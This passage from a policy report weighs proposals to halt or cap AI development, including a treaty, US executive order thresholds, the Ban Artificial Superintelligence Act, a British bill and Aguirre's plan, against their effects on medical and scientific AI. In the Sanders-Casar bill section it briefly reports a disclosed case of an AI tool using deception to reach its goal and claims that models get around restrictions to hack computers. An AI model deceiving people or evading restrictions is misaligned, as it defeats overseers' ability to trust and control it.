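*Article IV* allows exceptions and names medical technology as one possible field, along with self-driving vehicles and safety tests. An exception could permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or make approval the default for smaller runs. An exception would need a two-thirds majority of the treaty's executive council, and the agency's director-general would have to consider the activity safe.

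In Scher and colleagues' plan, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. If the two-thirds rule applied to that council, either country could veto any exception. A breast-screening model would probably get an exception easily if it ever needed one. Biologists could also apply for a successor to Evo 2, but approval would be less certain, because it is a research tool rather than a medical product, and a model that helps geneticists interpret harmful variants might also help someone design a virus.

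### What people could still do with existing models

Scher and colleagues want people to keep using current AI, so their proposed agreement would not withdraw existing general models. Penda could keep AI Consult, and scientists could keep their coding assistants.

Developers could also go on adapting existing models. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the post-training limit allows

10²³ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹¹

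tokens of further training. That is 600 billion tokens, not far short of the 771 billion in ESM3's training data. New versions of MedGemma or C2S-Scale would probably fit, although any that used more than about 60 billion tokens would need monitoring. But they would have to start from Gemma 3 or another model that already exists, because a new general model of that size and training would be illegal. With Gemma 3's 14 trillion tokens, the largest new model under the cap would have about 12 billion parameters.

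Scher and colleagues would also restrict chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hospital could still run gpt-oss-120b on one chip. But Claude's protein-design project used 12,500 chip hours, which would take 16 chips more than a month. A laboratory that wanted results sooner would have to use a monitored facility.

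Finally, the coalition would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, such as work on better training algorithms. Scher and colleagues say these restrictions are narrow but may need to be widened. The restrictions might cover some of biologists' own methods if those methods also made chatbots cheaper to train.

The agreement would cap all large training runs at a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. This would go well beyond a halt at today's scale, because new general models would have to be much smaller than the ones already in use.

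### Why an American order treated biology more strictly

A government can also set different thresholds for different kinds of model. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

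The thresholds probably differ because the two kinds of model become dangerous at different amounts of compute. A general model needs enormous amounts of compute to become very capable at many things, and the 10²⁶ threshold was about five times the compute used for GPT-4. A biological model needs far less because it learns only one subject, but that subject includes viruses and toxins. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed every biological model of the time, and one of 10²³ would have covered many ordinary language models.

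Evo 2 and Gemma 3 took almost the same amount of compute to train, but the order would have required a report only for Evo 2. Campaigners promise the opposite, to restrict general models and leave scientific ones alone. The order required only reporting, but a government that turned its thresholds into limits would stop the largest biological models while still allowing chatbots trained with far more compute.

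Another American bill uses only the higher threshold, and would put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under federal oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Training Evo 2 took about 2.3% of that number of operations, so this threshold would not cover today's biological models.

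### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar define the AI they want to ban by what it can do. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493) would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public.

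In a summary from early September 2026, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. News reports on the bill itself describe the cognitive test more narrowly. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both refer to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. A regulator could plausibly apply "match" to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but "exceeds" would be harder to apply.

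The difference may not matter much, because the bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, points to the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

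Schlangen argues that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites the evaluation group METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

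The criticism is largely right, judging by the wording that Schlangen quotes. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is hardly a great acceleration, but AlphaEvolve did automate part of the work. A court could decide that "automate" means replacing researchers altogether, in which case many of today's models would pass this test but still have to pass the others. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, mentions that AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute have disclosed a case in which an AI tool used deception to reach its goal.

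Companies could not safely wait for a court to decide. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", and Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The ban on possession is especially important for medicine and science because a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines possesses the model, even though it doesn't depend on the developer.

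The weapons trait could affect specialised systems too. If it applies to any AI system, a regulator would have to ask whether Evo 2 or a protein-design program could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's block on protein design in Claude Fable 5 is a response to the same risk. AlphaFold would probably be safer from restriction than design programs, since it predicts the shapes of molecules that its users specify. Transpara would be safer still, because finding tumours in mammograms helps with none of the listed activities.

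### The sponsors' case

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. He argues that it is irresponsible to let company leaders make the technology more advanced if they admit they are losing control of it. Casar adds that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments based on each company's own risk tolerance.

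The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair today's models and keep them in service. This is a better answer to Schlangen than either of them gave. Removing capabilities might work for a clinical assistant, which doesn't need to hack into computers, but it would work less well for writing scientific software, which takes the same coding skill as AI research.

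The sponsors' one-page summary mentions no exception for medicine or research, though the bill itself might include one. Without an exception, the pause would temporarily halt larger general models and leave existing ones in use. But the bill's ban on precursor traits would come close to withdrawing existing general models, or at least the strongest. Older models might remain in use. GPT-4o, which ran AI Consult in both of Penda's trials, could do little to automate AI research, although it might fail the test on deception.

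Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 when a new Congress begins. In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority and might win Republican support. That bill would not restrict clinical assistants, biology models or imaging software. Its effect on tools such as AlphaEvolve would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. According to Schlangen, the current bill uses the term once, without defining it.

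### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI on September 8, 2026. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or neutralise the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system would not meet this definition just by matching human ability, so the definition alone would leave today's models legal unless the government could show that they posed such a threat.

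The draft has its own precursors, however, and four of them are skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Anyone who deliberately tried to make an AI system meaningfully better at one of these skills would commit an offence. General models tend to improve at many things together, so developing a much stronger one would be risky. The draft sets no limit on compute, but it would require large suppliers of computing power to keep a customer register.

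These skills count only if the system can exercise them "independently", with no meaningful human control over the important steps. This makes specialised biology models less likely to be covered. Evo 2 proposes DNA sequences and people decide what to do with them, so it would be hard to argue that it develops weapons independently. An agent that chooses targets, runs design programs and orders proteins from a laboratory comes much closer to doing so. The American bill, as Roll Call describes it, requires only that a system can "uplift" weapons design, which a model can do while people remain in charge.

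The section on AI research is a more immediate problem for science. It would ban deliberate work on letting AI systems carry out AI research with "material autonomy", which means that they influence the designs or methods without a person approving these before each important stage. The draft's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include many scientific models. Under the draft, developing a tool in Britain to do what AlphaEvolve did for DeepConsensus could be a crime punishable by up to life in prison. Scientists might stay within the law by approving each stage, but they would lose some of the speed that makes automated search useful.

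The draft contains no exception for medicine or research. It also says that people accused of deliberately working towards superintelligence cannot defend themselves by showing that they intended "to produce benefits of any kind", or that the work was an adjunct to other research. Under the milder rules on precursor skills, ministers would have to explain why each set of precautions was no stricter than necessary, and the burden on a developer would have to be proportionate to the risk.

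Sobel told Parliament that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right", not a tool. His bill would mostly preserve the tools people already have. It comes closest to a halt on larger general models, although it restricts their skills rather than their size. Ministers could also order a company to stop using an existing model for up to six months at a time if they reasonably believed that one of the model's precursor skills was becoming a material risk to national security. They would have to justify each order and consider milder measures first.

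The bill is unlikely to pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers are exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### Aguirre's combination of limits

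Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* leaves more room for specialised AI than any of these texts. He is most worried about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, because they could replace people and would be hard to control. He would cap training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP and running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. Below those caps, the requirements depend on how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree. The examples in the table are this report's own.

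| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One property | AlphaFold (intelligence) | No requirement | Depends on the use and its risks |
| Two properties | A clinical chatbot (generality and intelligence) | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | An agent that runs its own research project | Government approval of a safety plan | Much stricter proof of safety and human control |

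A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for harm even if they had not been negligent.

These rules fit the cases fairly well. AlphaFold, Evo 2 and breast-screening software would need no permission for training. Clinical assistants could stay in use if developers proved the underlying models safe, and many patients might want that proof anyway. The strictest rules would apply to research agents, such as those that searched for new enzymes or designed proteins.

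Which tools stayed in use would depend largely on where regulators drew the line for "strong" autonomy. A coding agent that works alone for ten minutes has some autonomy, and one that works alone for a day has more, but no natural boundary separates them. Developers would have good reason to keep a product just below the line, for instance by making it ask a scientist's permission at every step.

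Aguirre proposes a cap on all large training runs, but in practice it would mainly halt larger general models, because only frontier models are anywhere near 10²⁷ FLOP. If regulators later lowered the cap, they could do so only for models that are strong in two or three of the properties, which would leave biological models such as Evo 2's successors under the original limit.

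## Whether specialised training could replace further general scaling

Aguirre would place few restrictions on specialised AI because he expects it to provide much of what people hope to get from stronger general models. Some supporters of a selective pause go further and think medicine could advance faster, at least for some years, if governments steered AI companies away from general models and towards fields such as biology.

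### The case for specialising

Supporters of a selective pause argue that today's models are very uneven in ability because a model is good at the tasks for which its developers collected data and built practice exercises. Both take money and labour, so work on one field leaves less for others. AI companies now spend heavily on coding and on automating AI research, which is the work that worries campaigners most. If governments banned that work and little else, the companies could move their chips and staff to biology or materials science. They might even cooperate with the ban, because they could still make a lot of money from specialised systems.

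These supporters also doubt that scientists would do well without a pause, because companies racing to make AI improve itself would want every chip they could get and could outbid any hospital or university. They accept that self-improving AI, if it worked as intended, would eventually advance science faster than would be possible under a pause, but they think this could take longer than most people expect.

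Their boldest claim is that a model might be 10 to 100 times better at biology if a developer spent a frontier model's whole computing and data budget on biology alone. This figure is a guess. Nobody has tried this, and it isn't clear what "ten times better at biology" would mean.

A rough calculation shows what such a budget might buy. Grok 4 took about 220 times as much training compute as Evo 2. If a developer used that much on a DNA model and increased the number of parameters and the amount of data equally, each would grow by

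√220 ≈ 15.

The model would have about 600 billion parameters and need about 140 trillion letters of DNA, and much of the extra DNA might do little to improve it. ESMC's accuracy at finding amino acids that touch rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 220 times as much compute would raise accuracy by a little over twice that amount, which would be useful but hard to describe as a hundredfold improvement.

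The money spent on general scaling might achieve more in the laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If each new protein structure costs $100,000, that sum would pay for almost 100,000 of them, about three quarters as many as biologists have published since the 1970s. The case for specialising is therefore stronger if the budget can also be spent on experiments.

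Supporters of a selective pause admit that enforcement is its weak point. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but to know what a company is training there, they would have to keep checking which data and exercises go into each run. A company could also claim that training its model on AI research makes it better at biology, and end up with the kind of model the pause was meant to prevent. If skills carry over between fields as little as these supporters believe, a regulator could test that claim and reject it. But the test would take time and expertise, and the company would know far more about its model than the regulator.

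### How far skills carry over

Training a model in one field can improve its performance in another, which AI researchers call transfer. If transfer is weak, training ever larger general models is a wasteful way to get better medical AI.

Some evidence suggests that medical and scientific AI depends only weakly on general-purpose frontier models. General models still predict protein structures less well than specialised ones, and GPT-5 read mammograms badly despite doing very well on medical exam questions. In an interview transcript on Versolexis, Hassabis says people call such systems "jagged intelligences" because they can be at PhD level in some subjects and below high-school level in others. He thinks at least some of the gaps have particular causes that developers can fix. For instance, a model may miscount the letters in a word because it doesn't see each letter separately.

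In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Developers have trained their models extensively on coding and mathematics. If those skills transferred easily to open-ended work, the agents would probably be better researchers by now.

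Other evidence suggests that transfer is strong. General models overtook AlphaProof at mathematics, and one of them solved two distant problems with the same trick. Most of the medically tuned models that Jeong and colleagues tested did no better than the general models they came from. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that in the four years AI took to learn to write most of the code at leading AI companies, it made similar gains in biology, physics, law and translation. But developers also collected data and exercises for many of those fields, so the gains might have come from training in each field rather than from transfer.

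How much general training helps with a specialised task probably depends on how similar the two kinds of data are. It helps with clinical notes, because doctors write in ordinary language and mention almost anything, but it helps much less with amino-acid sequences. MedGemma benefited from both kinds of training, since it started from a general model and medical training then raised its exam score by about 13 points. If this is right, spending on biology training could replace further general scaling for predicting how molecules behave, but it would be a poor substitute for general scaling in work that depends on reading and judgement.

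### The case for general researchers

*Levers for Biological Progress*, published by Asimov Press, quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He expects this to come from a very large number of copies of a model that works at the level of a leading expert, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

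Dario Amodei's argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) relies partly on the history of biology. A tiny number of researchers make most of the discoveries that open up a field, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign that such discoveries depend on skill and not just luck, in which case millions of skilled researchers should make many more of them.

The history may be weaker evidence than he thinks, because a scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money, better students and a bigger laboratory, all of which make a second more likely. Copies of a model would have the skill but not these advantages. Still, skill must explain at least some of the difference between scientists, and it would be surprising if a large supply of it had no effect.

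In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the trend would have to continue for "only a year or two longer" to produce the country of geniuses, so by his estimate today's models are not yet good enough. If he is right, a halt now would stop AI just short of the gains he expects. He is open to some restraint, however. *Alarmist Intelligence* (Prasannarajan, 2026) describes him as warning about AI that improves itself and talking of "pacing the frontier".

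Another argument for general AI is that medical progress depends on the wider economy. In 1925, no amount of spending on medical research could have put MRI scanners in hospitals. Physicists had not yet discovered the magnetic effect that the scanners use, and cooling the magnets takes large quantities of liquid helium, which required a whole industry that medical researchers would not have built. People who make this argument expect AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general digital workers, which could speed up every industry that medicine relies on. They also think the ability to do almost any job makes an AI both the most valuable kind and the hardest to control.

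This is a serious objection to the campaigners' claim, but it applies mainly to the long run. New industries need factories and power stations, and even with digital workers, people or robots would still need time to build them. Much of medicine also has more immediate problems. Penda's clinical officers often ignored good advice, and a more productive economy would not have changed that.

Hassabis has made remarks that support each side. He has said that if the decision had been his, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more things like AlphaFold, which might have cured cancer. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he also gives a reason to expect more systems like AlphaFold. He argues that most things in nature have stable structures that evolved and survived, so they should follow patterns that a neural network can learn. That would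 apply to cells as well as proteins.

But the University of Cambridge quotes him as saying he had always believed artificial general intelligence could be "the ultimate general purpose tool to understand the universe". In an interview with Harry Stebbings, transcribed on Versolexis, he says that returns to scaling are lower than at first but "still very substantial". These views are compatible with his regret if he regrets the order in which things happened. He seems to have wanted specialised science first and general AI later. Aguirre proposes something similar but would wait for proof of safety.

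### How cheap today's abilities could become

If general-purpose AI stopped scaling today, patients and scientists could still get more from it, because existing abilities would become cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score with any model on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

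GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.30 per physics problem in *TheoPhysEval*. If a clinic with 100,000 visits a year used a frontier model with the same amount of reasoning for each visit, it would pay about $230,000 a year, which few clinics could afford. The table shows how the price per visit would fall at three different rates.

| What keeps improving | Yearly fall | Now | After one year | After two years |
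| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, at Epoch AI's average rate | 13-fold | $2.30 | 18 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Algorithms and chips | 3.9-fold | $2.30 | 59 cents | 15 cents |
| Chips only | 1.3-fold | $2.30 | $1.77 | $1.36 |

In the first row, the clinic would pay less per patient after two years than the four cents GPT-4o cost in Penda's trial. In the last row, it would still pay $136,000 a year.

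The lower rates come from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), who tried to separate the causes of falling prices in *The Price of Progress*. They found that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year in total from April 2024 to November 2025, less than Roodman and Bye found. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, and then divided by the fall in chip prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure but cautions that it rests on a small number of open models over a short time. For the science test, the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

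The type of halt therefore matters a lot to the clinic. A halt on larger general models would still let developers look for better algorithms and train small models to do what a large one does now. But research that makes a model cheaper to run or train can also help developers build a stronger one for the same money. Scher and colleagues would restrict some of this research for that reason, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the restrictions were broad, the clinic's costs would be closer to those in the last row.

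Even without restrictions, the first row is probably too optimistic. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by a factor of 75 a year, and that the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. Benchmarks also differ from real work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 21,024 posted prices and found that, after adjusting for quality, the price per unit of text roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write much more text while reasoning. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimate of the yearly change moved by 0.49 log points, so none of these figures is very secure.

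Zhu and Epoch AI get different results partly because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score. A clinic would get savings like theirs only if it decided what standard it needed and kept switching to the cheapest model that met it. It would also have to pay to test each replacement.

A clinic could instead spend more on running an existing model to get better answers. Gundlach and colleagues find that about half of the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending on running the models. Letting a model reason for longer could therefore give patients some of the benefit of a larger one, although the returns would diminish.

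Clinics might not need to buy from a frontier company. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. If the frontier stopped advancing and developers could still train small models, those models would probably come to match much of what today's best models can do.

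### Limits that neither kind of AI removes

Amodei agrees that intelligence has limits and says it "isn't magic fairy dust" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year, partly because experiments take time. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI similarly expects the physical parts of scientific research to have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030.

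A standard formula from computing shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI can speed up a fraction f of a project by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 28.6% of their time gathering data. If AI made all their other work instantaneous but didn't speed up data gathering, projects would go 3.5 times as fast (1 / 0.286). Amodei's prediction amounts to a tenfold speed-up, which would require the work AI can't accelerate to take up less than a tenth of researchers' time.

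But the formula applies to a single project, and medicine could also progress by running more projects or choosing better ones. Only about one in sixteen drugs that enter trials passes all three phases. If AI helped companies choose drugs that were twice as likely to succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Helping to choose better drugs may be the most valuable thing AI could do for medicine. Specialised developers hope to achieve this with models of cells, and Amodei with better scientific judgement. Neither approach has yet been shown to predict which drugs will work in patients.

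Missing data are a bigger problem for specialised developers. A general model can at least draw on what doctors and scientists have written, but this includes many studies that are wrong or that nobody has repeated.

Institutions slow the adoption of both specialised and general-purpose AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of software that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software missed two thirds of cases. It was the kind of specialised system that campaigners want to keep, and hospitals could find out how badly it worked only by checking it against their own patients. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt new AI slowly, whether or not it is built on a general-purpose model.

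Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who stop thinking once they have identified an obstacle. They think anyone who points out that trials take years should also ask how to make them faster, for example whether computer simulations could replace some tests or regulators could work differently. Governments could make such reforms with or without a halt, and patients would benefit whichever kind of AI had found the drug. However, a halt would do more harm if trials were faster, because a better source of drug candidates adds little when testing is slow but would be worth much more if testing could keep up.

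### Chips and money

Specialised AI needs few of the chips it shares with general AI. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPU chips with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, that one quarter's chips could in principle do all the computation used to train Evo 2 in

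2.25 × 10²⁴ / (2 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2,800 seconds,

or about 47 minutes. Nobody could really spread the work over so many chips, but biologists clearly would not run out of computing power if chip production fell by half.

If frontier companies stopped training larger models, other buyers might pay a different price for AI chips. Demand still exceeds supply, so those buyers should also find chips easier to get. The effect could be modest, because frontier companies would still need chips to run existing models for their customers. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects smaller models to need huge amounts of hardware even under a cap. He also expects companies to make their systems better and more specialised once they can no longer make them bigger.

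Withdrawing existing general models would have a much larger effect. Second-hand chips would become very cheap, and a university could probably buy more than it could power. Over the following years, chipmakers would have less revenue to fund new designs, so progress would slow for everyone. Old chips would be enough for a long time for a field that trains models of AlphaFold's size, but not for one that hoped to spend a frontier-sized budget on biology.

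Funding for specialised research is harder to predict than its supply of chips. Google paid for AlphaFold 2 before ChatGPT existed, so specialised research doesn't need a boom in general AI, but some of it now benefits from one. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro with money that investors had given it to develop general models, and Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion while enthusiasm for AI was high. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Investors who had just lost money on AI companies might well avoid other AI companies, including those working on drug discovery.

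Moving a very small share of the money would make a large difference. Five per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in that one quarter would equal Biohub's $500 million commitment to collecting data on cells. But investors fund general AI because they hope to sell it to almost every business in the world, and a model of a cell has far fewer customers. They would have no particular reason to fund one after a halt. Aguirre suggests that the US government should fund scientific AI through a national programme run by the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and NIH. A selective halt would probably need a programme like this if legislators wanted specialised AI to make up for the general models they had stopped.
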